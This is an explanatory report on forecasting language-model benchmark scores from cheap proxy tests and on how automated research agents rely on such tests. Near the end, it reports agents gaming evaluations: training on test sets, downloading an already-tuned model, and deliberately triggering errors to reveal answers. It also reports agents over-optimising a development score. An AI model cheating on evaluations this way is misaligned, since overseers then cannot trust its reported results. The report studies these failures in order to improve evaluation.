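*Executive summary*, a reanalysis of the published data, reached the same result with independently written code. On average, about 4.5 per cent of newer models beat the MATH and IFEval curves, compared with the intended 2 per cent. The difference between these two benchmarks and the other four mostly disappeared when the reanalysis shuffled the dates, so it probably reflects a real change over time, though the reanalysis had only three pairs of periods to compare.

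Models of a given size can keep improving even when the relation between compute and scores is stable. In a separate analysis, Zhang and colleagues estimated the attainable score for a model with 13 billion parameters at the start and end of the period their data covers. It rose from 3 to 94 per cent on MATH and from 15 to 52 per cent on MMLU-Pro. Some of the MMLU-Pro gain may come from training small models on much more text, which uses more compute without adding parameters.

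The curves describe what developers have achieved with known methods. A developer could use the MMLU-Pro curve to set a realistic target for a new run, but a MATH target based on last year's models would probably be too low. Pretrained models scored close to the attainable level on MMLU-Pro but far below it on MATH and IFEval, so scores before post-training are less useful for predicting the finished model's performance on those two benchmarks.

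### When the next model is better than all the old ones

Developers most want predictions for models stronger than any before them, but these methods have the least data on such models. Most of PACE's held-out models had both stronger and weaker models in the calibration set, and the study doesn't separately report the error for the strongest held-out model. Song and colleagues acknowledge that errors may grow for a model with a new design or training method, and they recommend updating the calibration set regularly.

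The proxy questions can also become too easy. PACE's prediction is based on a weighted sum of 100 results, so it has a maximum. Two models that reach it would get the same forecast, even if one were a much better agent. Ruan and colleagues' components similarly stop rising once models get nearly everything right on the underlying benchmarks. Elo ratings keep rising, but they depend on which other models are in the comparison, so the same rating may not mean the same thing a year later.

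### When published scores are inflated

Training a model on the proxy questions makes its predicted agent score too high. Song and colleagues warn that developers could do this deliberately once they know which 100 questions PACE uses. They suggest keeping the questions private or drawing new ones for each evaluation.

If the benchmark being predicted has leaked, the forecast may match the published score and still overestimate the model's ability on new problems. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 both score about 81 per cent on SWE-bench Verified. On newer problems from January 2026, Wizwand's *Software Engineering on SWE-rebench January 2026 (test)* lists them at 43.8 and 52.9 per cent. The new problems may be harder, so the drop alone isn't evidence of leakage. But the two models differ by nine points on the new problems, despite scoring about the same on the older benchmark.

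Zhang and colleagues looked for leakage in AIME 2025, a mathematics competition. They predicted AIME scores from scores on an older benchmark, MATH-500, and checked whether models released after the competition did better than predicted. Across 90 models, they found no statistically significant increase, but the reanalysis's claim-by-claim results give an estimated effect of 0.58 in log-odds, enough to raise an expected score of 50 per cent to 64. The comparison was too imprecise to rule out a large effect, and it couldn't detect leakage that inflated scores on both benchmarks together.

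### Predicting the effect of a change to one model

A correlation across released models doesn't show how a change will affect a particular model, because released models differ in size, data and post-training all at once. Models with curated data or a different architecture sometimes outperform larger ones trained on more text, so Liu, Bertsch and colleagues compared 92 open models in *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* to find out how much such design choices matter.

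Of the 100 questions PACE selects to predict scores on SWE-bench Verified, at least 63 come from two benchmarks of visual puzzles and web pages, and only 7 involve writing code. The agent's task in SWE-bench Verified is to repair code from text. Song and colleagues explain that most of the models already pass the ordinary coding questions, so those questions can't separate them. The visual questions separate strong models from weak ones, but training a model on visual puzzles could raise its predicted score without making it better at fixing bugs.

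Song and colleagues suggest using PACE to monitor checkpoints and compare training settings, but they tested it only on finished models. Two checkpoints from the same run may differ by a point or two, less than PACE's average error of 3.8 points. The comparison could still work if PACE's errors were similar for both checkpoints and cancelled out. A developer could test this on pairs of its own past models that differ in a single choice and already have agent scores.

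Ruan and colleagues predicted how much writing out reasoning before answering would improve the mathematics scores of stronger models. They fitted one curve to the scores of many models answering directly and another to the scores of the same models writing out their reasoning first. The predicted benefit, which is the gap between the curves, grew for stronger models, and the predictions held for the larger models left out of the fit. This method takes little compute for a change in prompting, because researchers can apply the change to existing models. To study a change in pretraining data the same way, they would have to train new models on each version of the data.

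## More questions or more kinds of question: how to spend an evaluation budget

PACE's average error fell by less than a fifth when it used 400 questions instead of 25. Sixteen times as many questions should cut the error due to chance by about three quarters, so most of PACE's error must have had another cause.

A proxy test can mislead because its score depends too much on the particular questions in it, or because it measures the wrong ability. Perlitz, Bandel and colleagues (2023), in *Efficient Benchmarking (of Language Models)*, discuss these problems in terms of reliability and validity, which come from psychological testing. A test has high reliability if different questions of the same kind would give nearly the same result, and high validity if it measures the ability the developer wants to know about.

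More questions of the same kind make a test more reliable but not more valid. If the target depends on several abilities, a valid test has to cover them. An item here is a single question or task, and a criterion is a distinct ability or kind of task, such as repairing code or summarising a contract.

### How reliability limits a correlation

Let T be the score a model would get on an endless supply of items like those in the test. Its actual score is X = T + e, where e is chance error. Reliability is the share of the variation in X between models that comes from T. Validity, for this purpose, is the correlation between T and the target. If e is unrelated to T and to the target, then

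observed correlation = validity × √reliability

This is the same as Tripuraneni and colleagues' formula for the quality of a proxy, because reliability equals 1/(1 + noise/signal).

Suppose a developer wants to predict how well models will do a wide range of office work. A test of 1,000 programming puzzles has a reliability of 0.98 but a validity of only 0.5, so its correlation with the target is 0.49. A mixed test of 100 items has a reliability of 0.7 and a validity of 0.8, so its correlation is 0.67. Under the normal-distribution model used earlier, the puzzles would put 66 per cent of pairs of models in the right order and the mixed test 73 per cent. Making each test ten times as long would raise the correlation to only 0.50 for the puzzles, but to 0.78 for the mixed test.

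Noise in the target score also lowers the observed correlation, multiplying it by the square root of the target's reliability. A proxy can therefore look worse than it is if the target score comes from a small test.

### Dividing 1,000 items among criteria

A developer with a fixed number of items must decide how many criteria to spread them over. Suppose the goal is to estimate a model's average score, μ, over all the kinds of task that matter. The model's true score on criterion j is μ + c_j, where c_j varies between criteria with standard deviation s_c. Each item's result then differs from that true score by a chance amount with variance s_i². With k criteria and n items in each, the test score is μ, plus the average of k criterion deviations, plus the average of kn item deviations. If all the deviations are independent, the variance of the score is

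variance = s_c²/k + s_i²/(kn)

The second part shrinks with the total number of items, however the developer divides them. The first shrinks only with more criteria.

For items marked right or wrong, s_i² is about 0.25 when the model gets half of them right. The table uses that value, an s_c of 5 percentage points and 1,000 items in total. The standard error is the typical size of the chance error.

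| Criteria | Items in each | Standard error of the overall score, points | Standard error of one criterion's score, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 5.2 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 100 | 2.2 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 10 | 1.7 | 15.8 |

With a single criterion, the error would be 5 points even with unlimited items. A suite of four tasks, such as Vals AI's RSI Index, would have an error of at least 2.5 points at this spread, no matter how often the developer ran each task. Most of the benefit of adding criteria comes from the first ten. After that, the total number of items is the main limit.

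The last column shows that spreading the budget over more criteria makes each criterion's score less precise. With 10 items per criterion, each score has a standard error of about 16 points, three times the true spread between criteria. A developer could use the overall score to choose between two models, but couldn't tell from the separate scores which ability needs more training data.

The same formula works for comparing two models on the same items, but the result then depends on how much one model's lead varies from criterion to criterion. Suppose model A leads model B by 3 points on average, the lead varies between criteria with a standard deviation of 5 points, and the models get different results on a quarter of the items. The standard errors are then almost exactly those in the table, and the chance of ranking the models wrongly is 28 per cent with one criterion, 9 per cent with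 ten and about 4 per cent with 100. If A led by the same margin on every criterion, spreading the items over more criteria would not make the ranking more reliable.

A pilot study can estimate s_c. If the average scores on 20 criteria, with 100 items each, have a standard deviation of 7.1 points, their variance is 0.0050. Chance in the items contributes 0.25/100, or 0.0025. The remaining 0.0025 is s_c², so s_c is 5 points.

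### When a new criterion is expensive

Adding a criterion usually costs more than adding an item to an existing one, because someone has to collect material, build an environment and check the grader. If a criterion costs c₀ to set up and c₁ for each item, the whole test costs k(c₀ + c₁n). Multiplying this cost by the variance gives

(s_c² + s_i²/n) × (c₀ + c₁n)

The number of criteria has cancelled out, so the best n is the one that makes this product smallest. Setting its derivative with respect to n to zero gives

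best n = √(c₀s_i² / (c₁s_c²))

The budget doesn't appear in this formula, so a developer with more money should add criteria and keep the number of items in each the same.

With the values above, s_i²/s_c² is 100. If a criterion costs $100 to set up and an item costs $1 to run, the best n is 100 items per criterion. A budget of $10,000 then covers 50 criteria and gives a standard error of 1.0 point. The error rises to 1.7 points with either 1,000 items per criterion, when the same budget covers only nine criteria, or 10 items per criterion, when it covers 90. Using half or twice the best n raises the standard error by only 6 per cent.

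The developer pays the setup cost once but pays for the items again with every model it tests. With 25 candidate models, each item effectively costs $25, and the best number of items per criterion falls from 100 to 20. Fewer items per criterion is also better for long agent tasks, unless their environments are just as expensive to build.

### When breadth makes a test worse

The formula treats the criteria as a random sample of what the target requires, which is a strong assumption. Criteria also often overlap. Suppose the deviations of any two criteria have a correlation of 0.5, perhaps because the criteria are all multiple-choice exams. The standard error with 100 criteria would then be 3.9 points instead of 1.7, and adding more exams would barely reduce it.

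Irrelevant criteria do more damage. Suppose the target is one broad ability that accounts for half of the variation between models on each relevant criterion, and the rest is specific to that criterion. The average of ten relevant criteria then has a correlation of 0.95 with the target. Adding ten unrelated criteria, each with the same spread, lowers the correlation to 0.88. If those ten all measure the same irrelevant habit, such as writing long answers, it falls to 0.57, which is lower than the 0.71 for a single relevant criterion.

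Badly made criteria can have the same effect. A grader that rejects correct answers may favour models that have learned its quirks, as the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified may have done. A criterion on which every candidate gets the same score doesn't change the ranking, but it wastes money.

Developers can also get more from the items they already have, as Patel and colleagues did by combining three measurements of each expert solution.

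### Cutting HELM a hundredfold

HELM, a large suite from 2022, was an early test of this trade-off. It ranked models on 16 scenarios, including question answering and summarising, with about 65,000 examples in total. Evaluating one model could cost more than $10,000 or take more than 4,000 hours of chip time.

Perlitz and colleagues took the published results of 37 models and resampled the scenarios at random 1,000 times, with replacement, to see how much the models' ranking changed. They did the same with the examples. The ranking depended heavily on the choice of scenarios but hardly at all on the choice of examples. With a tenth of the examples, the ranks were nearly the same, and with one in 400, the models still fell into the same small groups.

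The variance formula gives a similar result. With the values used above and equal numbers of examples per scenario, HELM's standard error would be 1.3 points. Removing 90 per cent of the examples would raise it to 1.4, but removing half the scenarios would raise it to 1.8. Perlitz and colleagues therefore advise against saving money by dropping data sets, which was common practice.

A developer can cut more examples when the models being compared are further apart in the ranking. Neighbours often swapped places even with every example included. A quarter of the examples kept the chance of a swap below 5 per cent for models two places apart, and a hundredth was enough for models much further apart. Perlitz and colleagues used this to design a version of the suite that starts with a small sample and tests further only if the model might rank near the top. On seven newer models, it gave ranks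 close to the full suite's with up to 200 times less compute.

Spreading the budget also helped with prompts. HELM ran each question with three different sets of worked examples. Perlitz and colleagues found that using three times as many questions, each with one randomly chosen set, was more reliable. In the scenarios where this was possible, it saved more than half the compute with no loss of reliability.

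HELM's method of combining scores caused a separate problem. It scored each model by its average win rate against the other models, so adding a weak model could change the order of two strong ones. The top two models swapped places depending on whether the comparison included a smaller model from one of their developers. A developer that compares candidates by win rate could have the same problem.

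These results assume that HELM's 16 scenarios are a sample from many equally good ones. If those 16 had covered exactly the abilities that mattered, resampling them would have exaggerated the uncertainty.

### Choosing items by difficulty

Random cuts treat all items alike, although some separate the models much better than others. Item response theory, which researchers developed for human exams, estimates how useful each question is. Its usual formula is

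P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the item's difficulty, and a is its discrimination, which sets how sharply the chance of success rises with ability. A model whose ability equals the item's difficulty has a 50 per cent chance of answering correctly. If its ability is one unit higher, the chance is 73 per cent when a = 1 and 95 per cent when a = 3. Researchers estimate a and b from past results showing which models answered which items correctly. An item has high discrimination if strong models pass it and weak ones fail.

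Once researchers know the difficulties, they can compare models that answered different questions. They can also work out how much a model's result on an item will reveal about its ability:

information = a² × P × (1 − P)

An item gives the most information about a model's ability when the model has an even chance of success. For an item with discrimination a = 2, the information is 1.0 at a 50 per cent chance but only 0.19 at 95 per cent. The standard error of the ability estimate is roughly one divided by the square root of the total information, so 16 items at 50 per cent give about the same precision as 84 at 95 per cent.

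Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025), in *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, used this to choose items one at a time. After each answer, their method updates the ability estimate and selects the unused item with the most information. They fitted the item values to public results from 102 models, then followed six other models through training on six benchmarks. The method chose easy items early in training and harder ones as the models improved.

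The table shows validity as the average gap between a model's rank on one benchmark and its rank on another that tests a similar ability. A smaller gap means higher validity.

| Items per benchmark | Random items, ordinary accuracy | Random items, estimated ability | Adaptive items, estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
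| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptive items did slightly better than 500 random ones, but increasing the number of adaptive items from 50 to 500 reduced the gap only from 8.8 to 8.3. With 50 items, the test was probably already about as reliable as it needed to be, and most of the remaining gap probably came from differences between the two benchmarks, which more items can't remove.

Adaptive selection also made training curves smoother. With 500 items, jumps in the score between checkpoints were about half as large as with random items. Estimating ability from 500 random items didn't reduce the jumps, so the improvement came from choosing better items.

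The method also avoids faulty questions, because they tend to have low discrimination. A random set of 100 MMLU questions contained 0.75 mislabelled ones on average, compared with 0.01 in the adaptive sets. When Hofmann and colleagues stopped the test once its estimate was precise enough, it took about 20 questions early in one training run and more than 80 in the middle.

### Predicting unfamiliar tasks from 16 items

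Hofmann and colleagues found that fitting each benchmark separately worked better than fitting one model to all six. Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, studied the harder problem of predicting a model's scores on tasks it had never attempted. They collected results from 65 models on 109,564 items covering 163 tasks, and repeatedly fitted their method to 55 models and tested it on the other ten.

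One version of item response theory gives each model one general ability and three narrower ones, and each item has weights that show how much it depends on the narrower ones. With 16 items chosen to suit the model, the method predicted accuracy on 112 other tasks with an average error below 7 percentage points. With 128 items, the error was still between 5 and 6 points.

Part of that error was unavoidable because the actual scores came from only 128 items per task. If a model's true accuracy is 50 per cent, even a perfect forecast of it will differ from the score on a test of that size by about 3.5 points on average, purely by chance.

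In the experiment, predictions from a fixed number of randomly chosen items generally improved when the items were spread across more tasks. This agrees with the variance formula, and the tasks were far more varied than HELM's.

Items also varied in cost. On GPT-4o, a question about errors in tables cost 60 times as much as one about world religions. Krumdick and colleagues therefore divided each item's expected information by the number of tokens it usually takes. This reduced the tokens needed to reach a 7-point error from 141,000 to 22,000. Choosing items at random took almost 400,000. Choosing the cheapest items regardless of information didn't work well.

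The 112 tasks were new to the model being tested, but the other 55 models had already answered the questions in them. The method therefore can't predict scores on a new benchmark until older models have taken it. Many of the tasks are parts of the same benchmark, so an unfamiliar task might closely resemble a familiar one. The main analysis leaves out reasoning models, which generate far more tokens, although a preliminary check suggested similar results for them.

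### Which benchmarks help small-scale decisions

A developer comparing small training runs also has to choose which benchmarks to use. *Signal and Noise* proposes a simple way to identify useful ones:

signal = (highest score − lowest score) / average score

noise = standard deviation over the last few checkpoints / average score

The signal is the spread of scores among models trained with similar compute, and the noise is how much the score varies between successive checkpoints of one run, or the average of that variation over several runs. Suppose small models trained on 25 data sets score between 30 and 40 on one benchmark, and a typical model's score varies by 0.5 points between checkpoints. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 20. On another benchmark, the scores range from 50 to 52 and vary by 0.2 points between checkpoints, so the ratio is about 10. The first benchmark is better for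 choosing between data sets, even though it is noisier.

The study tested this on the DataDecide models, using those with 60 to 750 million parameters to predict how the 1-billion-parameter models would rank. Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio had a correlation of 0.79 with decision accuracy, while signal alone and noise alone correlated only weakly with it. On HellaSwag, for example, the models' scores were steady but very close together.

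Measuring noise from checkpoints requires no extra training, because developers already save them. To check whether this could replace repeating the full training run, the researchers trained 20 models with 1 billion parameters each, half with different starting parameters and half with the text in a different order. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between these models also varied more between checkpoints, with R² values of 0.82 and 0.86.

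Noise also limits how accurately a score can be forecast. Across 30 tasks, the noise in a 13-billion-parameter model's final checkpoints correlated at 0.65 with the error of scaling-law predictions. Four tasks had similar errors of 2 to 3 per cent but very different amounts of noise, so the accuracy of the forecasts on the noisier tasks may have been partly luck.

Developers can use the ratio to improve a benchmark. Averaging scores over several checkpoints made small-scale predictions more accurate, and so did removing noisy parts of a benchmark, even when fewer than half of the questions remained. With a fixed budget, dropping noisy questions can therefore be better than adding new ones.

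However, the ratio measures only reliability. The small and large models took the same benchmark in the ranking test, so the result shows whether a ranking holds as models get larger, but not whether the benchmark measures an ability the developer needs. The signal also depends only on the best and worst models, so one unusually bad data set could make a benchmark look useful for separating the good data sets even if it isn't.

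### How many agent tasks are enough for a decision

Huang (2026), in *How Many Tasks Are Enough for Agent Benchmark Decisions?*, used finished agent evaluations to find out how early a developer could have stopped testing. The study replayed the recorded results in many random orders and checked whether the winner on part of a benchmark was also the winner on the whole.

Huang named a winner, or concluded that the tested agent wasn't ahead, only when at least 95 per cent of random resamples of the observed tasks agreed. The tasks also had to cover every group in the benchmark, such as each code repository, roughly in proportion to its size. Otherwise he left the comparison unresolved. He counted a share of tasks as enough if the conclusions were wrong in at most 5 per cent of cases in either direction and at most 25 per cent of comparisons remained unresolved.

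| Benchmark | What the agents do | Tasks | Agents compared | Share of tasks needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld | Operate everyday apps through code | 585 | 18 | 15% |
| tau-bench | Serve airline, retail and telecom customers | 278 | 4 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repair software | about 500 | 13 | 90% |
| SWE-bench Lite | Repair software | about 300 | 24 | more than 95% |

On SWE-bench Verified, comparisons using a quarter of the tasks rarely gave a wrong answer, but only because the rule left 94 per cent of comparisons unresolved. Reporting only the error rate would have made a quarter of the tasks look sufficient.

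Detecting a small lead takes far more tasks than detecting a large one. Suppose two agents get different results on a quarter of tasks. A 10-point lead then takes about 65 tasks to reach 1.64 standard errors above zero, a common threshold, and a 2-point lead takes about 1,700, more than any of these benchmarks has. On SWE-bench Lite, 55 per cent of the tasks were enough to tell whether one agent led by more than 5 points, and 35 per cent were enough for a margin of 10.

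Close scores don't explain why SWE-bench Verified needed so many more tasks than AppWorld, because about 70 per cent of the pairs on both benchmarks were more than 10 points apart. SWE-bench Verified also needed 90 per cent of its tasks at all three margins. Huang links this partly to the repositories, which the test covered properly only near the end. When he relaxed the coverage rule by one task per repository on SWE-bench Lite, 75 per cent of the tasks were enough. Some of the required budget therefore depends on how strictly he defined coverage.

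Running the cheapest tasks first was a poor way to save. On tau-bench, the cheapest quarter of the tasks used only 11.5 per cent of the cost, but it never covered the three kinds of customer service properly and missed four of the five cases in which one agent led another by more than 5 points. With only four agents, the exact error rate means little, but Krumdick and colleagues also found that low cost alone was a bad guide to which tasks to run.

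Huang's results describe how well part of a benchmark predicts the rest of it. A developer who wants to know how agents will do on new tasks also faces the uncertainty in s_c, which remains even after running the whole benchmark.

### When shortened tests fail

In *Are We Testing Too Much?*, Ling, Lin and colleagues (October 2026) reviewed 119 papers on shortening benchmarks and found no proportion of items that developers can safely remove from every benchmark.

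Methods that learn from earlier results often fail because the earlier models are too few or too similar. On an item with a discrimination of 1, models with abilities from −2 to 2 would have chances of success from 12 to 88 per cent, so a moderate number of models would be enough to show that the item is useful. If the abilities ran only from −0.2 to 0.2, the chances would range from 45 to 55 per cent, and with ten models a useful item could easily look useless, or the reverse. A developer who calibrates a test only on versions of its own model may have this problem.

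Another failure occurs when a new model is much stronger than the earlier ones. Hofmann and colleagues point out that their method gives the same maximum difficulty to every question that no earlier model answered correctly. A better model would quickly reach those questions, and the test would have no way to rank them by difficulty. Ling and colleagues report that simple random sampling can do as well as more elaborate methods after a large jump in performance. They recommend testing a short benchmark on later models and entire model families that weren't used to build it.

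A short test can largely preserve the overall ranking of models but reverse the order of two with similar scores. Ling and colleagues advise leaving comparisons between such close models unresolved or running more of the benchmark.

As with PACE, the cost of building a short test can cancel the savings. If the full benchmark costs $100 per model and a developer calibrates on 50 models, the calibration costs $5,000. A short version that costs $2 per model saves money only after the developer has used it on more than 50 further models. Adaptive tests also take longer because each answer determines the next question, so the developer can't run all the questions at once.

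One safeguard is to combine predictions from earlier models with a random sample of the new model's answers:

estimate = average predicted score on all items + average of (actual − predicted) on the random sample

Suppose the predictions average 62 per cent, but the new model does 8 points better than predicted on 50 randomly chosen items. The corrected estimate is then 70 per cent. If the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 0.4, the estimate has a standard error of 5.7 points, compared with up to 7.1 for the same 50 items without predictions. Better predictions would reduce it further. If the new model behaves so differently that the predictions are useless, the estimate is still correct on average, but it is no more precise than one from a plain random sample and may be less precise.

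## Automated research agents that work from cheap tests

AI agents now do much of this experimental work. An agent edits training code or builds a data set, runs a small experiment, reads the score and decides what to try next. It can make hundreds of changes that nobody checks, so it relies on these small experiments even more than a human team does.

### Four tests of research ability

The Vals RSI Index measures how well agents do this work. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successor models, which then build better ones. In the October 2026 version, Vals AI gives each agent four tasks with fixed limits on time and hardware, and grades one finished result per task.

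| Task | What the agent has to do | Limits | Starting point | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | Shrink 100 MB of Wikipedia without losing anything | 24 hours, 1 chip | 2.92 bits per byte | 1.24 |
| Small-model training | Improve a program that trains a small language model | 24 hours, 1 chip | 1.37 bits per byte | 0.85 |
| Harness engineering | Help a fixed model grade web applications as people do | 12 hours, no chips | 50% agreement | 93.6% |
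| Post-training | Make a 35-billion-parameter model better at financial research | 30 hours, 16 chips | 35.4% correct | 59.4% |

A score of 0 means the agent did no better than the starting point, 0.5 means it matched the reference, and 1 means it reached what Vals AI considers the theoretical best. The scale is logarithmic. Going from 0.5 to 0.6 requires a 14 per cent smaller file, a 7 per cent lower loss, 32 per cent fewer disagreements or 30 per cent fewer wrong answers, depending on the task. The index is the average of the four scores.

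Some references are harder to match than others. For small-model training, the reference is a model from 2019. For harness engineering, it is the agreement between two people, and for post-training, the score of a recent commercial model, Muse Spark 1.2.

Three of the 27 agents beat the reference in small-model training, and Claude Fable 5.2 came within 1 per cent of it in compression. On the other two tasks, the best scores were only 0.23 and 0.35. In post-training, seven agents improved the model, two left its performance unchanged and 18 made it worse. The 20 that did not improve it all score zero, so GPT-5.5, whose model fell to 1.5 per cent, ties with Kimi K3, which returned the original model unchanged.

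### A lead that depends on one task

Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 have the two highest averages.

| | Claude Fable 5.2 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.50 | 0.46 |
| Small-model training | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| Harness engineering | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| Post-training | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Average of all four | 0.3775 | 0.3725 |
| Average without harness engineering | 0.440 | 0.447 |

Fable 5.2 leads on average across all four tasks, but Opus 5.5 leads if we leave out either harness engineering or compression. The gap in the averages is so small that rounding the task scores to two decimal places could account for it.

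Four tasks are too few to tell whether Fable 5.2's average lead of 0.005 is real. The lead varies between tasks with a standard deviation of about 0.05, so the variance formula from the previous section gives the average a standard error of 0.026. If the lead is real, confirming it would take about 290 tasks of this kind. But Fable 5.2 beats GPT-6 Astra on all four tasks, so their order doesn't depend on which ones Vals AI chose.

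Each score also comes from a single research campaign, and the same agent might score differently on a second attempt. The harness results are based on 205 graded steps, so each agent's agreement rate has a standard error of about 3 percentage points. Fable 5.2 scored 78.7 per cent and Opus 5.5 scored 74.0 per cent.

Vals AI has not reported checking the index against real successor models. The tasks resemble parts of a developer's work, but we don't know whether an agent with a higher index would build a better model. Testing this would require several agents to each build a full model on the same budget, or a developer to compare agents' scores with their contributions to its own models.

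### How agents choose between their experiments

Running more experiments didn't reliably produce better results. In small-model training, GPT-5.6 Sol recorded 114 trials and ended with a loss of 0.95 bits per byte, worse than most other agents. Claude Fable 5.1 recorded 47 trials and reached 0.85.

Some agents chose their final design or checkpoint using a test that didn't predict the final score. In harness engineering, GPT-6 Astra chose a design that judged applications from their source code. The design looked strong on the 12 applications available during development but agreed with people only 67.8 per cent of the time on 24 new ones, ten percentage points less than GPT-5.6 Sol's design. In post-training, Gemini 3.8 Flash chose a checkpoint by whether the model completed simulated tasks, which revealed little about whether it could answer real financial questions. The model's score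 fell from 35.4 to 3.5 per cent.

Fable 5.1 avoided this mistake. It trained two new versions of the model that used tools better but didn't give better answers. It rejected both and submitted the original model with guidance on finance added to the prompt, which raised the score to 40.0 per cent.

Development scores were also noisy. Qwen 3.8 Max found that identical harnesses could get different scores, so it submitted unchanged copies alongside its new designs to measure the variation. As a result, it rejected several changes that had looked like improvements. Its final harness scored 70.7, 73.2 and 74.6 per cent in three evaluations, so a gain of a point or two in one evaluation would have been weak evidence of improvement.

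### Improving five subjects at once

The Vals post-training task covers one subject, so an agent is not penalized for making the model worse at others. In *ParetoRSI-Gym*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve a model in mathematics, science, medicine, finance and programming together, and kept a second set of tests hidden from them. (This is a different Wang and Wu from the study of learning rates.)

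An agent has five rounds to improve a pretrained model. In each round, it has about 30 minutes to search Hugging Face, a public library of models and data, and select up to 40,000 training examples. It also chooses the learning rate and the earlier checkpoint to continue from. A fixed program then fine-tunes the model and runs the visible tests. The agent sees the scores and the model's individual answers, and updates its notes for the next round. A filter rejects training examples that share long runs of text with any test question, including the hidden ones.

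Wang and colleagues tried three agents on three base models with 3 to 7 billion parameters. They took the checkpoint with the best average score on the visible tests and measured how much its hidden-test scores differed from the starting model's.

| Agent | Average change on hidden tests, points |
|---|---|
| Claude Code with Claude Opus 5 | +2.3 |
| Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol | +0.6 |
| CheetahClaw with DeepSeek V4 Flash | −0.3 |

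Most of Claude Code's gain came from Ministral, where it added 5.3 points on average, compared with 1.6 for Qwen and almost nothing for Olmo 3. The largest single gain was 14.8 points in medicine on Ministral, which had often failed to end its answers with an option letter. Some of that improvement came from learning the answer format rather than medicine.

Mathematics scores often fell. Claude Code's selected checkpoints lost more than 4 points on both Qwen and Ministral, and CheetahClaw's lost 8.7 on Qwen. In one run on Olmo 3, Claude Code's first round lowered the mathematics score by 20.1 points. The agent had a limited number of training tokens, so it looked for short worked solutions to fit more of them in. Training on these made the model's answers shorter, but it needed long answers to solve the problems. In the next round, the agent used a seventh as many mathematics examples, with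 much longer reasoning, and the score rose above its starting level.

Agents might have caught such problems sooner by reading the data. In 49 of the 50 rounds the team logged, the agent chose its training examples without reading any of them in full.

In seven of the nine combinations of agent and base model, the best visible score came before the last round. If Claude Code had always returned its final checkpoint instead of the one from its best round, its average gain would have been about 1.0 point instead of 2.3. On Qwen, a gain of 1.6 points would have become a loss of 0.7.

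The later rounds produced worse models, and the visible tests could detect these declines. When Wang and colleagues followed one run in detail, the visible and hidden scores moved in the same direction, and in programming the hidden score rose further. The declines therefore don't show that the agents had over-optimised the visible tests. However, only programming uses a different benchmark for its hidden test. In the other four subjects, the hidden test is another part of the same benchmark, so the experiment provides little evidence on whether gains in those subjects would carry over to different kinds of question.

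The best round also differed between subjects. Taking each subject's score from its own best round would have added 2.0 points on average, but those scores come from five checkpoints, and no single model achieved them all. Chance could explain much of that gain, because most scores varied by 1 to 3 points between repeats with different random seeds. If five equally good rounds differed only by noise with a standard deviation of 1.7 points, the best would be expected to score about 2 points above their average.

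Wang and colleagues also let a person decide which of the agent's examples to use. The average gains were 1.3 points on Qwen, 12.2 on Ministral and 1.2 on Olmo 3, compared with 1.6, 5.3 and 0.2 for the best agent on each. Nearly all of the advantage came from mathematics on Ministral, where the model trained on the person's selection scored 65.7 per cent and the agent's model scored 34.6. The person's choices lowered Qwen's science score by 6 points and Ministral's by 8.

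### When the development score stopped tracking the target

*A-Evolve-Training*, by Shi, He and colleagues, gives a clearer example of over-optimisation. Their agents post-trained a 30-billion-parameter Nemotron model for an NVIDIA logic-puzzle competition. In each round, one of eight agents reran the baseline to measure noise, and the other seven tried different changes. The agents compared results using their own development score, while the competition's public leaderboard provided an outside measure.

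| Round | Development score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Starting recipe | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

Over the first two rounds, the development score rose by 0.05 and the leaderboard score by 0.04. In round 3, the development score rose by another 0.09, but the leaderboard score rose by only 0.01. Agents had found ways to raise the equation-puzzle part of the development score from about 0.65 to as high as 0.82. When they later gave these puzzles less weight in training, that part of the development score fell, but the leaderboard score didn't.

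For round 4, the system changed the agents' goal from maximising the development score to finding changes that might lower it but raise the leaderboard score, such as rebalancing the kinds of puzzle in the training data. The final model came eighth among roughly 4,000 entries, 0.01 behind the leader.

The correlation between the two scores would have given little warning that the agents had found a way to raise one without the other. It is 0.88 across the five rows of the table, which would indicate a good proxy under the normal-distribution model, but most of that agreement comes from the early rounds, before the agents had found the method.

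Shi and colleagues consider the change of strategy a discovery by the system. But the agent that set the strategy already had fixed instructions to trust the leaderboard over the development score and to watch the gap between them. The result comes from one campaign, and the last gain of 0.01 could be noise. The system also consulted the leaderboard after every round, so it had become a proxy too. Only a test on new puzzles could show whether the leaderboard score was still reliable.

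Agents can also raise a score by cheating. *The State of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a review on a personal blog, describes a post-training benchmark in which some agents trained on the test set or downloaded a model someone else had already tuned. In another benchmark, an agent deliberately built a program that failed, because the error messages revealed the correct answers. A developer can prevent some of this by keeping the final test and its answers where the agent can't access them.

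### Trying five-minute gains on a deeper model

Autoresearch, released in 2026 by Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, reduces the research loop to one chip, one file of code and one score. An agent edits a program that trains a small language model, then trains the model for five minutes. If the loss on held-out text falls, the agent keeps the change; otherwise it restores the previous version. The agent can run about 12 experiments an hour, or 100 overnight.

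The fixed time limit makes it easy to compare very different changes on the same chip, since a larger model has to improve results enough to make up for running more slowly. But it also favours changes that help within five minutes, even if they hurt in longer runs. In the reinforcement-learning runs described earlier, for example, small batches gave better results at first and worse ones later.

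*The State of Recursive Self-Improvement* puts the number of attempted changes at about 700, of which the agent kept 20. Some of those could have been luck. If none of the 700 changes had any effect and the scores varied at random, the agent would still beat its previous best about six times:

1/2 + 1/3 + ... + 1/701 ≈ 6.1

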